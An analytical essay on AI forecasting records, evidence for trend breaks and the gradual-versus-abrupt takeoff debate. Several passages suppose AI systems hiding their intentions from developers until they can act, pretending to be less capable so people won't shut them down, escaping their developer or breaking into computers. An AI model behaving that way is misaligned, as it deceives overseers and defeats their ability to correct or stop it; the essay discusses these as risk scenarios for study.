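People who tried a tool and gave it up have outdated expectations of it. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, someone who last tried a chatbot 18 months ago has missed 21 points of progress, nearly the whole gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That person should be astonished even if progress has been steady. Surprise from someone who used the previous model last month is much better evidence that the trend has broken.

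Professionals can recognise good work in their field, but they tend to overestimate how hard it is for a machine to produce. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had competed as a teenager in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. In 2021 his snap judgement was that an AI had no chance of winning a gold medal there by 2025. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at the problems and the medal cut-offs, without seeing any new progress in AI. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he called his first judgement a classic case of "overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain". Karpathy's reversal on coding agents is stronger evidence of a broken trend than most professionals' surprise, but his claim was about whether agents worked for him, so steady progress crossing a threshold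 of usefulness would explain it as well as a break would.

AI researchers know the benchmarks, but their casual opinions are unreliable. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt reports that experts in hallway conversations had underestimated progress even more than hired generalist forecasters did. Experts who gave numerical predictions, with a small reward for accuracy, did better than the generalists. He thinks experts' formal predictions were better partly because they took more effort, and perhaps partly because the experts who bother to register a forecast are the better ones.

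Staff at AI labs can watch a model's loss fall during training and test the model for months, so a score that surprises them is fairly good evidence of a broken trend. Their surprise at a product's popularity is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's staff, for example, underestimated demand for ChatGPT. Outsiders also rarely learn what the staff expected until the company has a product to sell.

The ratio of 12 applies to a recorded forecast only if the forecaster is usually right about how uncertain to be. Suppose another forecaster's ranges are so narrow, or so low, that results fall outside them 40% of the time when trends hold and 90% of the time when trends break. The ratio is then 2.25, and the surprise raises the chance of a break only to 20%. How strongly a surprise suggests a break therefore depends partly on how accurate past forecasts about AI have been.

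### The MATH contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Among other things, forecasters predicted the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, as of 30 June in each of the next four years. When the best score was 6.9%, they predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025. On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%.

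In log-odds, the MATH score rose almost four times as far as the forecasters had expected, and it reached their 2025 level three years early. Steinhardt had thought their MATH forecasts were aggressive. The result on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, was also outside their 90% range. But progress was slower than they predicted on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, so they weren't too pessimistic about everything.

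This surprised people with recorded forecasts, but it is weak evidence of a broken trend, because MATH was new and had hardly any trend yet. Few researchers had tried hard to do well on it, and a first serious attempt often brings a large gain. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The forecasters would also have looked much better if Google had published a day later, after the contest's deadline.

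Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score on that date was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had put a 41% chance on a lower score. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, at his 66th percentile. The crowd forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU, with a median of around 72.5% when he made his forecast.

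GPT-4 astonished the public in the spring of 2023, but its score on this exam was unremarkable by the standard of two sets of careful forecasts made eight months before its release. Those forecasts were better evidence than the news of whether GPT-4 had broken the trend on the exam.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The best-known recorded disagreement about AI progress is between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects more abrupt change. They had argued for months about how smoothly AI would develop and struggled to find a disagreement they could check soon, but eventually settled on the Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16%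 or higher, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Google reported the same standard for one of its models. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. The market on the bet later resolved as yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

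Christiano had written down in advance how much the result should change his mind. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, because he had given it twice the probability Christiano had. No gold would earn Christiano only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano also said that a gold might raise his chance of a hard takeoff, an abrupt rise to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.3, well below the 12 in the forecaster example.

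He explained this restraint by saying that when he made the forecast, there was "~no trend to extrapolate" for AI at the Olympiad, and few people had been working on automated theorem proving. His surprise at the result therefore shows that he misjudged the problem's difficulty or the effort companies would put in, but not that progress broke from an established trend.

The forecast was also nearly four years old by then, so it can't show when anything changed. In 2025, before the contest, the market stood at 45%, so people who had followed it had little reason to be shocked by the gold. Christiano described public progress in AI mathematics since his forecast as "near the 90th percentile" of what he had expected. A surprise that mild justifies a modest likelihood ratio. If results that high come up 10% of the time without a break and 40% with one, an initial 10% chance of a break rises to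 31%.

Whether the event in Christiano's 4% forecast happened depends on how the hardest problem is defined. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only a handful of contestants had managed, so a newspaper could fairly have reported that an AI had solved the hardest problem. But Christiano's rule replaced problem 6 with problem 3 in years when problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, as in 2024, and the system failed problem 3. In 2025 neither winning model solved problem 6, so by his definition the event never happened.

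### Panels of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has the broadest record of predictions. In 2022 it brought together 169 people, some of them experts and others superforecasters, who are generalists with a history of accurate forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what later happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
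|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Faster progress in language models would raise all four results together, so the superforecasters' four questions are not independent. Multiplying their probabilities gives odds of about one in 32,000, which overstates the evidence against their view of AI. The four surprises amount to one large mistake about the speed of AI, perhaps with another about mathematics.

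The institute also compared the forecasters with simple rules. Across all the resolved questions, which covered climate and weapons as well as AI, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts but still didn't clearly beat that rule. So when a result surprises experts, it is worth checking whether it also departed from the trend.

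Its more recent panels' forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five problems out of 15, according to a reader's comment on the post. When the experts answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more of the 15 about one time in six. The experts' forecast was too low, but this result is weak evidence that it was wrong by five years.

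The survey in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by December, so they were predicting a slowdown, whether or not they meant to. The published record was also out of date, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the survey opened. The surprise at METR's figure in May was therefore partly about a model that already existed.

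### Three causes of expert surprise

An expert can be surprised because the trend really broke. The sign is that a mechanical extrapolation also fails, as it did for anyone who kept extending the Epoch index's old line after 2024. That break probably contributed to the surprise over the Olympiad, since the forecasts were made in 2021 and 2022 and the winning OpenAI model was a reasoning model.

A second cause is a forecast that ignored the trend or the latest data. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed 55%. According to Steinhardt, they hadn't accounted for Minerva's score of 50%, which came out around the time they were answering, and some may have run out of time to update. Their MMLU forecasts were also too low well before the 2024 break. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave the 2024 score a 50% chance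 of passing a level that the superforecasters had given it only a 5% chance of passing.

The third cause is that people forecast capability correctly but guess wrong about use. Forecasts for 2025 are a good example, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Median forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
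| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Only the cybersecurity forecast was far off. The bug-fixing score, on SWE-bench Verified, came in slightly below the forecast in the same year that ended with programmers declaring that coding agents had suddenly begun to work. If agents had improved abruptly that winter, the improvement would be expected to show up on that benchmark. One benchmark near its ceiling isn't conclusive, but the result supports the view that programmers were surprised by how useful the agents had become, rather than by a break in the capability trend.

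AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Someone who had made only the revenue prediction would have been surprised, but would have been wrong to infer that the models had improved faster than expected.

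### Remembered forecasts and chosen trends

People who didn't write their forecasts down tend to misremember them. In 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow were. When later asked to recall their answers, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This hindsight bias hides surprises, because a researcher who gave an AI gold medal little chance in 2021 may sincerely remember having thought it quite possible.

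Memory can also exaggerate a surprise. A programmer who now relies on agents may remember last year's agents as useless, though they already did a fifth of the work. Either error makes remembered expectations less reliable than recorded ones.

Trends have a similar problem, because anyone can look for a smooth line after the event. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a dispute about OpenAI's early GPT models, which Yudkowsky thought had arrived surprisingly suddenly. Matthew Barnett pointed out that they had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text. The pseudonymous researcher Gwern replied that the scores on that test don't reveal the point at which a model stops being a toy and becomes useful. Yudkowsky called Barnett's kind of argument a shell game, in which abilities jump and somebody then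 points to a line that stayed smooth.

Christiano answered that he would forecast revenue, jobs or any existing benchmark assuming gradual change, and that critics who disliked those measures should name others. That is the right response for future events, because a trend chosen in advance can turn out to be wrong. It doesn't support a trend that somebody chose after seeing the result.

OpenAI's announcement of its Olympiad result contains a trend line drawn after the fact. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes Wei's ranking of four mathematics tests by how long top humans need for a problem, which is about 0.1, 1, 10 and, for the Olympiad, 100 minutes. The sequence has no dates, and the four tests with their tenfold steps were chosen after OpenAI's model had succeeded at the Olympiad, so it is weaker evidence of a law of growth than it looks. If OpenAI had published the sequence a year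 earlier with a date for the next step, the gold medal would have strongly supported it.

A single smooth or broken trend, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence of whether AI progress has stayed steady. Suppose there are 20 independent measures of progress, and that after a real break each still has a 20% chance of looking normal. The chance that at least one looks normal is then about 99%, so a defender of steady progress would nearly always find one. If no trend has broken and each measure has a 5% chance of looking abnormal, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Real measures overlap, which lowers both figures, but the problem remains.

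Epoch's straight line for reasoning models has the same weakness, because Epoch fitted it a year after GPT-5 came out and it had to pass fairly close to that model's score. A line fitted before GPT-5's release in August 2025 would have been a harder test of whether the model was on trend. Epoch's line may still be right, and later scores will test it fairly if Epoch reports them on the old scale.

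### What to write down before a release

The remedy is to record, before a model comes out, the result that a simple extrapolation predicts and the range of results that would not be surprising. The record should include the name and version of the test, the test conditions (time limit, tools, harness), a date, and what would count as a break in the trend. It also needs a rule for doubtful cases, like the one Christiano had to spell out for his market.

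Suppose the best score on some test is 40%, and its log-odds have been rising by 1.5 a year. Extrapolating gives 59% for a model due in six months. If past six-month gains have ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 in log-odds, any score from 47% to 69% would be unsurprising. A score of 65% would then be good progress on the existing trend. A score of 80% would need a gain of 1.8, more than twice the expected 0.75. It would be worth investigating as a possible break, after checking that the test, the harness and the price hadn't changed.

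A separate entry should cover use, because the score forecast and the usage forecast can fail independently. It might include how many of ten saved tasks the model must complete before it is worth paying for, and how many people will be using the product three months later. The ten-task test is a stricter version of Mollick's list of tasks that AI almost manages. If the score falls within its range but the usage forecast fails, the most likely explanation is a threshold, a price cut or publicity. If the score is far above its range, a break in the trend becomes a serious possibility.

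The record should also include the forecaster's reasons, because a forecast can be right only because its errors cancel, and a forecaster who was right that way is more likely to miss next time. When Steinhardt reviewed his reasons for his MATH forecast, he found that he had named most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. He had also overlooked that a new model might have less specialised training than the previous record-holder, which would lower its score.

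After a dozen or so entries, the record gives the most important number in the likelihood ratio, the chance of a surprise when the trend hasn't broken. A forecaster whose 90% ranges missed once in twelve releases with no break can assume that chance is low. One whose ranges missed five times should widen them before treating a sixth miss as evidence that the trend has broken.

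## What usefulness thresholds imply for gradual takeoff

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether very powerful AI would arrive gradually or all at once, and the dispute continues. Smooth progress can make a tool useful quite suddenly, so the smooth trends that people on the gradual side often cite can't by themselves show that a takeoff would feel gradual to the people living through it.

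### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made the gradual view testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even in this "slow takeoff" the economy would grow about six times as fast as it does today. Christiano gave a fast takeoff, in which the one-year doubling comes first, about a 30% chance.

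AI Impacts applied the same rule to estimates of past world output, checking whether the economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period at most four times as long. Christiano intended "fast takeoff" to describe a change more abrupt than any in the historical record, though he thought the rise of farming might have come close.

His main reason is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. Before anyone builds an AI that could take over the world, somebody should build a slightly worse one, and it should already change the economy enormously. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that already looked very strange.

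Investment makes gradual takeoff more likely. Christiano argues that anyone who can raise the money to train a world-conquering AI could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained one that merely transformed the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime. When many well-funded teams are looking for such profits, they tend to build the intermediate systems. He accepts that jumps happen in neglected fields. He thinks DeepMind's AlphaGo jumped ahead of earlier Go programs by a few years of normal progress because a large laboratory had taken up a problem previously left to individual programmers.

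People also smooth the effect by doing whatever AI can't. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a published conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives this as a general reason to expect few thresholds in AI's impact. If an industry needs 100 tasks and AI can do five, people do the other 95. When AI can do 15, people do 85. The work speeds up without machines taking over from people at any one moment.

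### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay with written comments and then a live debate, both published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agrees that a slightly worse system will come first, but not that it will have nearly the same effect. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint that people find smooth trend lines only after the event. It imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. When its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark, but when it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The AI improved at the same rate in both years, but only someone who already knew the right measure and the levels at which important changes would occur could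 have predicted what happened in the second.

Some actions are also worth attempting only if they are nearly certain to succeed. An AI that can hide 95% of its intentions from its developers has good reason to behave well until it can hide all of them, and then act. Yudkowsky thinks it could get from 95% to 100% within hours.

Human evolution is the most awkward case for the gradual view. Chimpanzees have nearly all the same brain structures as people but no science or industry. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, so it missed easy gains, while AI companies will look for anything that makes their products more useful. Yudkowsky answers that the leap shows, whatever its cause, that a small change to a mind can produce abilities in many fields at once. That is a good reason to think such changes exist, but it is little evidence about whether AI developers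 will find one suddenly or approach it in small, profitable steps.

Yudkowsky's most quoted analogy is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is k times the size of the one before. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with k = 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with k = 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. He argues that, similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving itself may be only slightly different from AI that is great at it.

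The analogy depends on how long a generation lasts. Ten thousand generations of neutrons can pass in under a second, but improving an AI takes months. Suppose AI's research ability first doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes x times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take 119.5 months if x is 0.999 and 120.5 months if x is 1.001, a difference of one month in ten years. If x is 0.5, as in Christiano's example, the doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and all of them together take 24 months. A runaway therefore requires x to fall well below 1, and if it fell gradually, people could see the doublings getting shorter. It could fall suddenly if people had been holding the process back. Christiano agreed that a hard takeoff would be very likely if developers refused for unrelated reasons to use AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds.

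### The bet they didn't make

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer-term test in Codex, the code-writing model that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. Christiano expected a series of slightly less bad coding assistants. He guessed that revenue would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. They discussed a bet on whether revenue would grow smoothly or in jumps but never settled the terms.

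If revenue had started at $10 million in September 2021 and doubled every year, it would have reached about $210 million by February 2026. By then, Claude Code alone had a run rate of over $2.5 billion, more than double its level six weeks earlier. Christiano's guess was much too low, and revenue grew less smoothly than he expected. But programmers had several years of poor and then mediocre assistants before the good ones, as he predicted. Yudkowsky deserves little credit for predicting this outcome because his forecast allowed for almost any outcome.

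### One trend and a hundred tasks

Thresholds don't by themselves favour either side, because the result depends on how far apart they are. Suppose the world's work consists of 100 equally large tasks, all of them needed in fixed proportions. Once AI can do a task, it does it at almost no cost, and people spend their time on the remaining tasks. If AI can do n of the tasks, output compared with the starting level is:

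output = 100 / (100 − n)

The Epoch index rises by 14 points a year in both versions. The thresholds are spread evenly over 140 points in one version and over 14 points in the other.

| Tasks AI can do | Output | Thresholds spread over ten years | Thresholds within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times | after 1 year | after 5 weeks |
| 25 | 1.3 times | after 2.5 years | after 3 months |
| 50 | 2 times | after 5 years | after 6 months |
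| 75 | 4 times | after 7.5 years | after 9 months |
| 90 | 10 times | after 9 years | after 11 months |

In the ten-year version, output doubles between the second and sixth years and does not double within a single year until the ninth. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. In the one-year version, output doubles within six months, with no four-year doubling beforehand. The index alone would not distinguish the two versions, because it follows the same straight line in both.

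The four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling only if the period lasts at least four years. Output first reaches double its starting level halfway through the period, and the first one-year doubling begins two years before the end, so the halfway point must come at least two years before the end.

The example also shows a limit to Ngo's argument. If people do the tasks that AI can't, automating the first 50 tasks only doubles output. Automating the next 40 multiplies it by five, and automating the last ten removes the limit set by human labor. Relying on people therefore keeps the early gains small and concentrates growth at the end. Yudkowsky gave Ngo a similar reason for expecting AI to have little effect on world output until it could bypass human economies entirely.

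### What would bring thresholds together

Many tasks could have thresholds close together if they share a requirement, such as reliability. For example, employers in many industries might all wait for a 95% success rate before using AI.

A missing skill could have the same effect. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests long-term memory and continuous learning as examples. An AI that forgot each day's work might be unable to replace any employee, however clever it was otherwise. If developers solved the memory problem, AI could at once automate every job for which memory was the only missing skill. Christiano would reply that removing such a valuable obstacle would attract a lot of money, and that partial solutions would come first. That is plausible for memory, because everyone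 knows about the problem, but less so for an obstacle that nobody has identified.

AI could also speed up AI research, which would make it cross widely spaced thresholds more quickly. Suppose the index rises 14 points in the first year and the rate then doubles every year. The index would gain 140 points in less than three and a half years instead of ten, and the example would fail Christiano's test. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the hypothesis that systems able to run all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the finished AI, would start such a feedback loop.

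AI becomes useful at different levels of capability in different jobs, because jobs differ in how easily the work can be checked and whether it requires physical labour or a licence. Even office tasks of similar length can require very different levels of capability, as the low scores on freelance projects showed when compared with the MIT results. Law and regulation spread out the effects further. Yudkowsky noted that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but that getting permission to sell it takes years. An AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change when patients received it.

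### Davidson's estimate of the gap

Tom Davidson tried to estimate the spread in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms.

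Davidson thought AI that could do all cognitive tasks would need between ten times and a billion times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of them, with about 10,000 times the most likely. He expected effective compute to grow roughly tenfold a year before AI began to contribute much to research. At that pace, closing the gap would take one to nine years. Investment and AI's own contributions to research shorten the time, so his central estimate was about three years. He expected AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks within another year.

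The gap is the weakest part of the model, because nobody has measured it directly. Davidson estimated it from loose comparisons, including the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and the small difference in brain size between less and more capable people. The brain-size comparison suggests that thresholds are close together, but they are probably far apart if the GPT comparison understates the gap.

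He also had to decide how far plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. Economists describe this with a number, ρ, which is lower when the tasks are harder to substitute for one another. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks in unlimited amounts and people divide their time among the rest, the example becomes:

output = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

If tasks are done in fixed proportions (ρ at minus infinity), automating half of them doubles output. Davidson used a ρ of −0.5, which gives an eightfold rise. With that value, the thresholds would have to be spread over about six years, instead of four, to pass Christiano's test. At Davidson's central pace of 80 tasks in three years, the example would fail the test with either value of ρ, because all 100 tasks would take less than four years. But that pace describes what AI could do, and real output would also depend on how quickly firms used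 it.

### Dangerous abilities

Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a story about Sable, a fictional AI that learns to escape its developer, design viruses, persuade people and do AI research, and eventually defeats humanity. The philosopher Will MacAskill has objected that an AI is unlikely to gain all these abilities with little warning, because language models have improved gradually. He still thinks events could move very fast, over months or years.

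One reply, from early 2026, is that the objection rests on confusing intelligence with the ability to outwit people. An AI that gained one IQ point a day would go from sometimes to reliably outwitting people fairly quickly, just as a chess program's chance of winning changes fastest when its rating is close to its opponent's. The reply's recent example is coding agents, which went from somewhat useful to widely praised in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. This example is weaker than it sounds because agents had been spreading on GitHub at a similar rate for months.

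The more slowly AI's success rate rises, the more warning people would have. At the rate in METR's data, success on a single task takes about two and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. For an attack with 32 steps that must all succeed, the overall success rate would make the same rise in about 21 months if each step improved at that rate. People testing for such a change would have time to notice it, unless progress sped up.

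But an attacker who can try again without penalty doesn't need a reliable AI. If the attempts are independent, an AI with a 2.3% chance of success has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At METR's rate, an AI would reach a 2.3% chance more than three years before it had a 90% chance on a single attempt. A tester who ran ten attempts with the 2.3% AI would see no successes about four times in five, and might reasonably report that the AI couldn't do the task. If a single failure would expose the AI, as in Yudkowsky's example of concealment, it instead has to be very reliable before it acts.

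The same early-2026 reply acknowledges that these abilities might arrive years apart, which would give researchers time to study each one while the AI was still fairly safe. But the delay could also increase the danger. If the ability to do AI research came last, it would arrive in a system that was already very persuasive. Also, nobody is testing for every dangerous ability.

If Anyone Builds It compares possible thresholds in AI to the difference between chimpanzee and human brains, which have similar parts but differ three- or fourfold in size. AI models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, according to an unofficial estimate the site cites. That is five or six steps of the size that separates chimpanzees from people, and none of them produced as dramatic a change. There could still be a threshold at a larger scale, but this makes size alone a poor guide to where it might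 be.

The site also says that the book's main claim doesn't depend on thresholds. The book argues that AI will eventually surpass people at predicting and steering the world, and that the result will be fatal whether this happens quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter because they leave less time to act. Evidence for gradual progress therefore doesn't refute the book's central claim, though it weakens the story about Sable.

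### Why world output may give no warning

Christiano's test would identify a slow takeoff only after output had doubled. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that economic growth is a bad way to measure AI timelines and takeoff speeds. He is most concerned about the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change the outcome. It could come well before or well after world output speeds up, and he thinks it will probably come before. He put the chance of a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition at about 85%, compared with Christiano's 30%.

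Power can change hands with little effect on total output. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire in 1521 without any visible change in world economic growth. An AI able to break into most of the world's computers could likewise be a serious danger while the economy kept growing at 3% a year.

Output is also a poor measure of extreme progress in part of the economy. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI makes cheaper and half on things it doesn't affect, and they keep buying everything in the same proportions. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, they can buy about 1.8 times as much of everything. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, they can buy about twice as much. The second change in technology is vastly larger, but measured output would hardly show the difference.

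Deception could also hide the warning. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that expects to be able to build a decisive weapon in a year and knows that people would turn it off if they found out. It would have reason to pretend to be less capable in the meantime. Companies would then get less work out of it, and output would grow more slowly than its true abilities would allow.

Even a visible change may not produce a response. Christiano expected that by the time extremely powerful AI arrived, "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky compared this with the Covid pandemic, which came in fairly predictable waves and alarmed almost everyone, but governments didn't rush to build more vaccine factories, and regulators kept to their usual pace.

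The two views imply different preparations. In a gradual takeoff, people can test weaker systems and learn from their failures, so influence over governments and companies matters a great deal. In an abrupt one, the safety methods the first developer has ready must work the first time. But a gradual takeoff isn't necessarily safer, because it may involve many competing developers and politics that change faster than anyone can plan for.

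### Whether one developer gains a decisive lead

People often assume that an abrupt takeoff would put one company or country in control. A small lead can matter more when thresholds fall close together. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another in the example of 100 tasks. If the thresholds are spread over ten years, the leader's AI can do two or three more tasks than its rival's. If they all fall within one year, it can do 25 more, and nine months into that year the leader's technology would allow twice the output of its rival's.

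A rival three months behind still crosses the same thresholds, so the lead is decisive only if the leader can turn it into lasting control within those three months, for instance by disabling the rival's computers. Whether it can depends on security, politics and the leader's willingness to try, none of which can be inferred from the shape of the capability curve.

A self-improvement loop would widen the gap more. If both developers' doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, the leader is a quarter of a doubling ahead after the first year. After 21 months it is a full doubling ahead, and ten weeks later it is more than two doublings ahead. This requires the leader to keep its improvements secret and the loop to continue without running short of chips or experiments.

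Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about where such a lead might come from. Yudkowsky thinks breakthroughs often happen just outside the areas that get most of the money, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor, so a small team could spend a billion dollars on the right idea before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Christiano thinks this becomes unlikely once companies are spending hundreds of billions on closely related technology. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment jumped from $100 billion in total to a trillion dollars in a single year, because companies would have had no time to fill the gaps.

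Leads on public benchmarks have been short so far. DeepSeek's R1 was about two months behind the frontier, and Anthropic and OpenAI both had models at the top of the Epoch index in November 2026. These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test, and a developer with a much stronger model could keep it secret. The public knew about Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to announce it.
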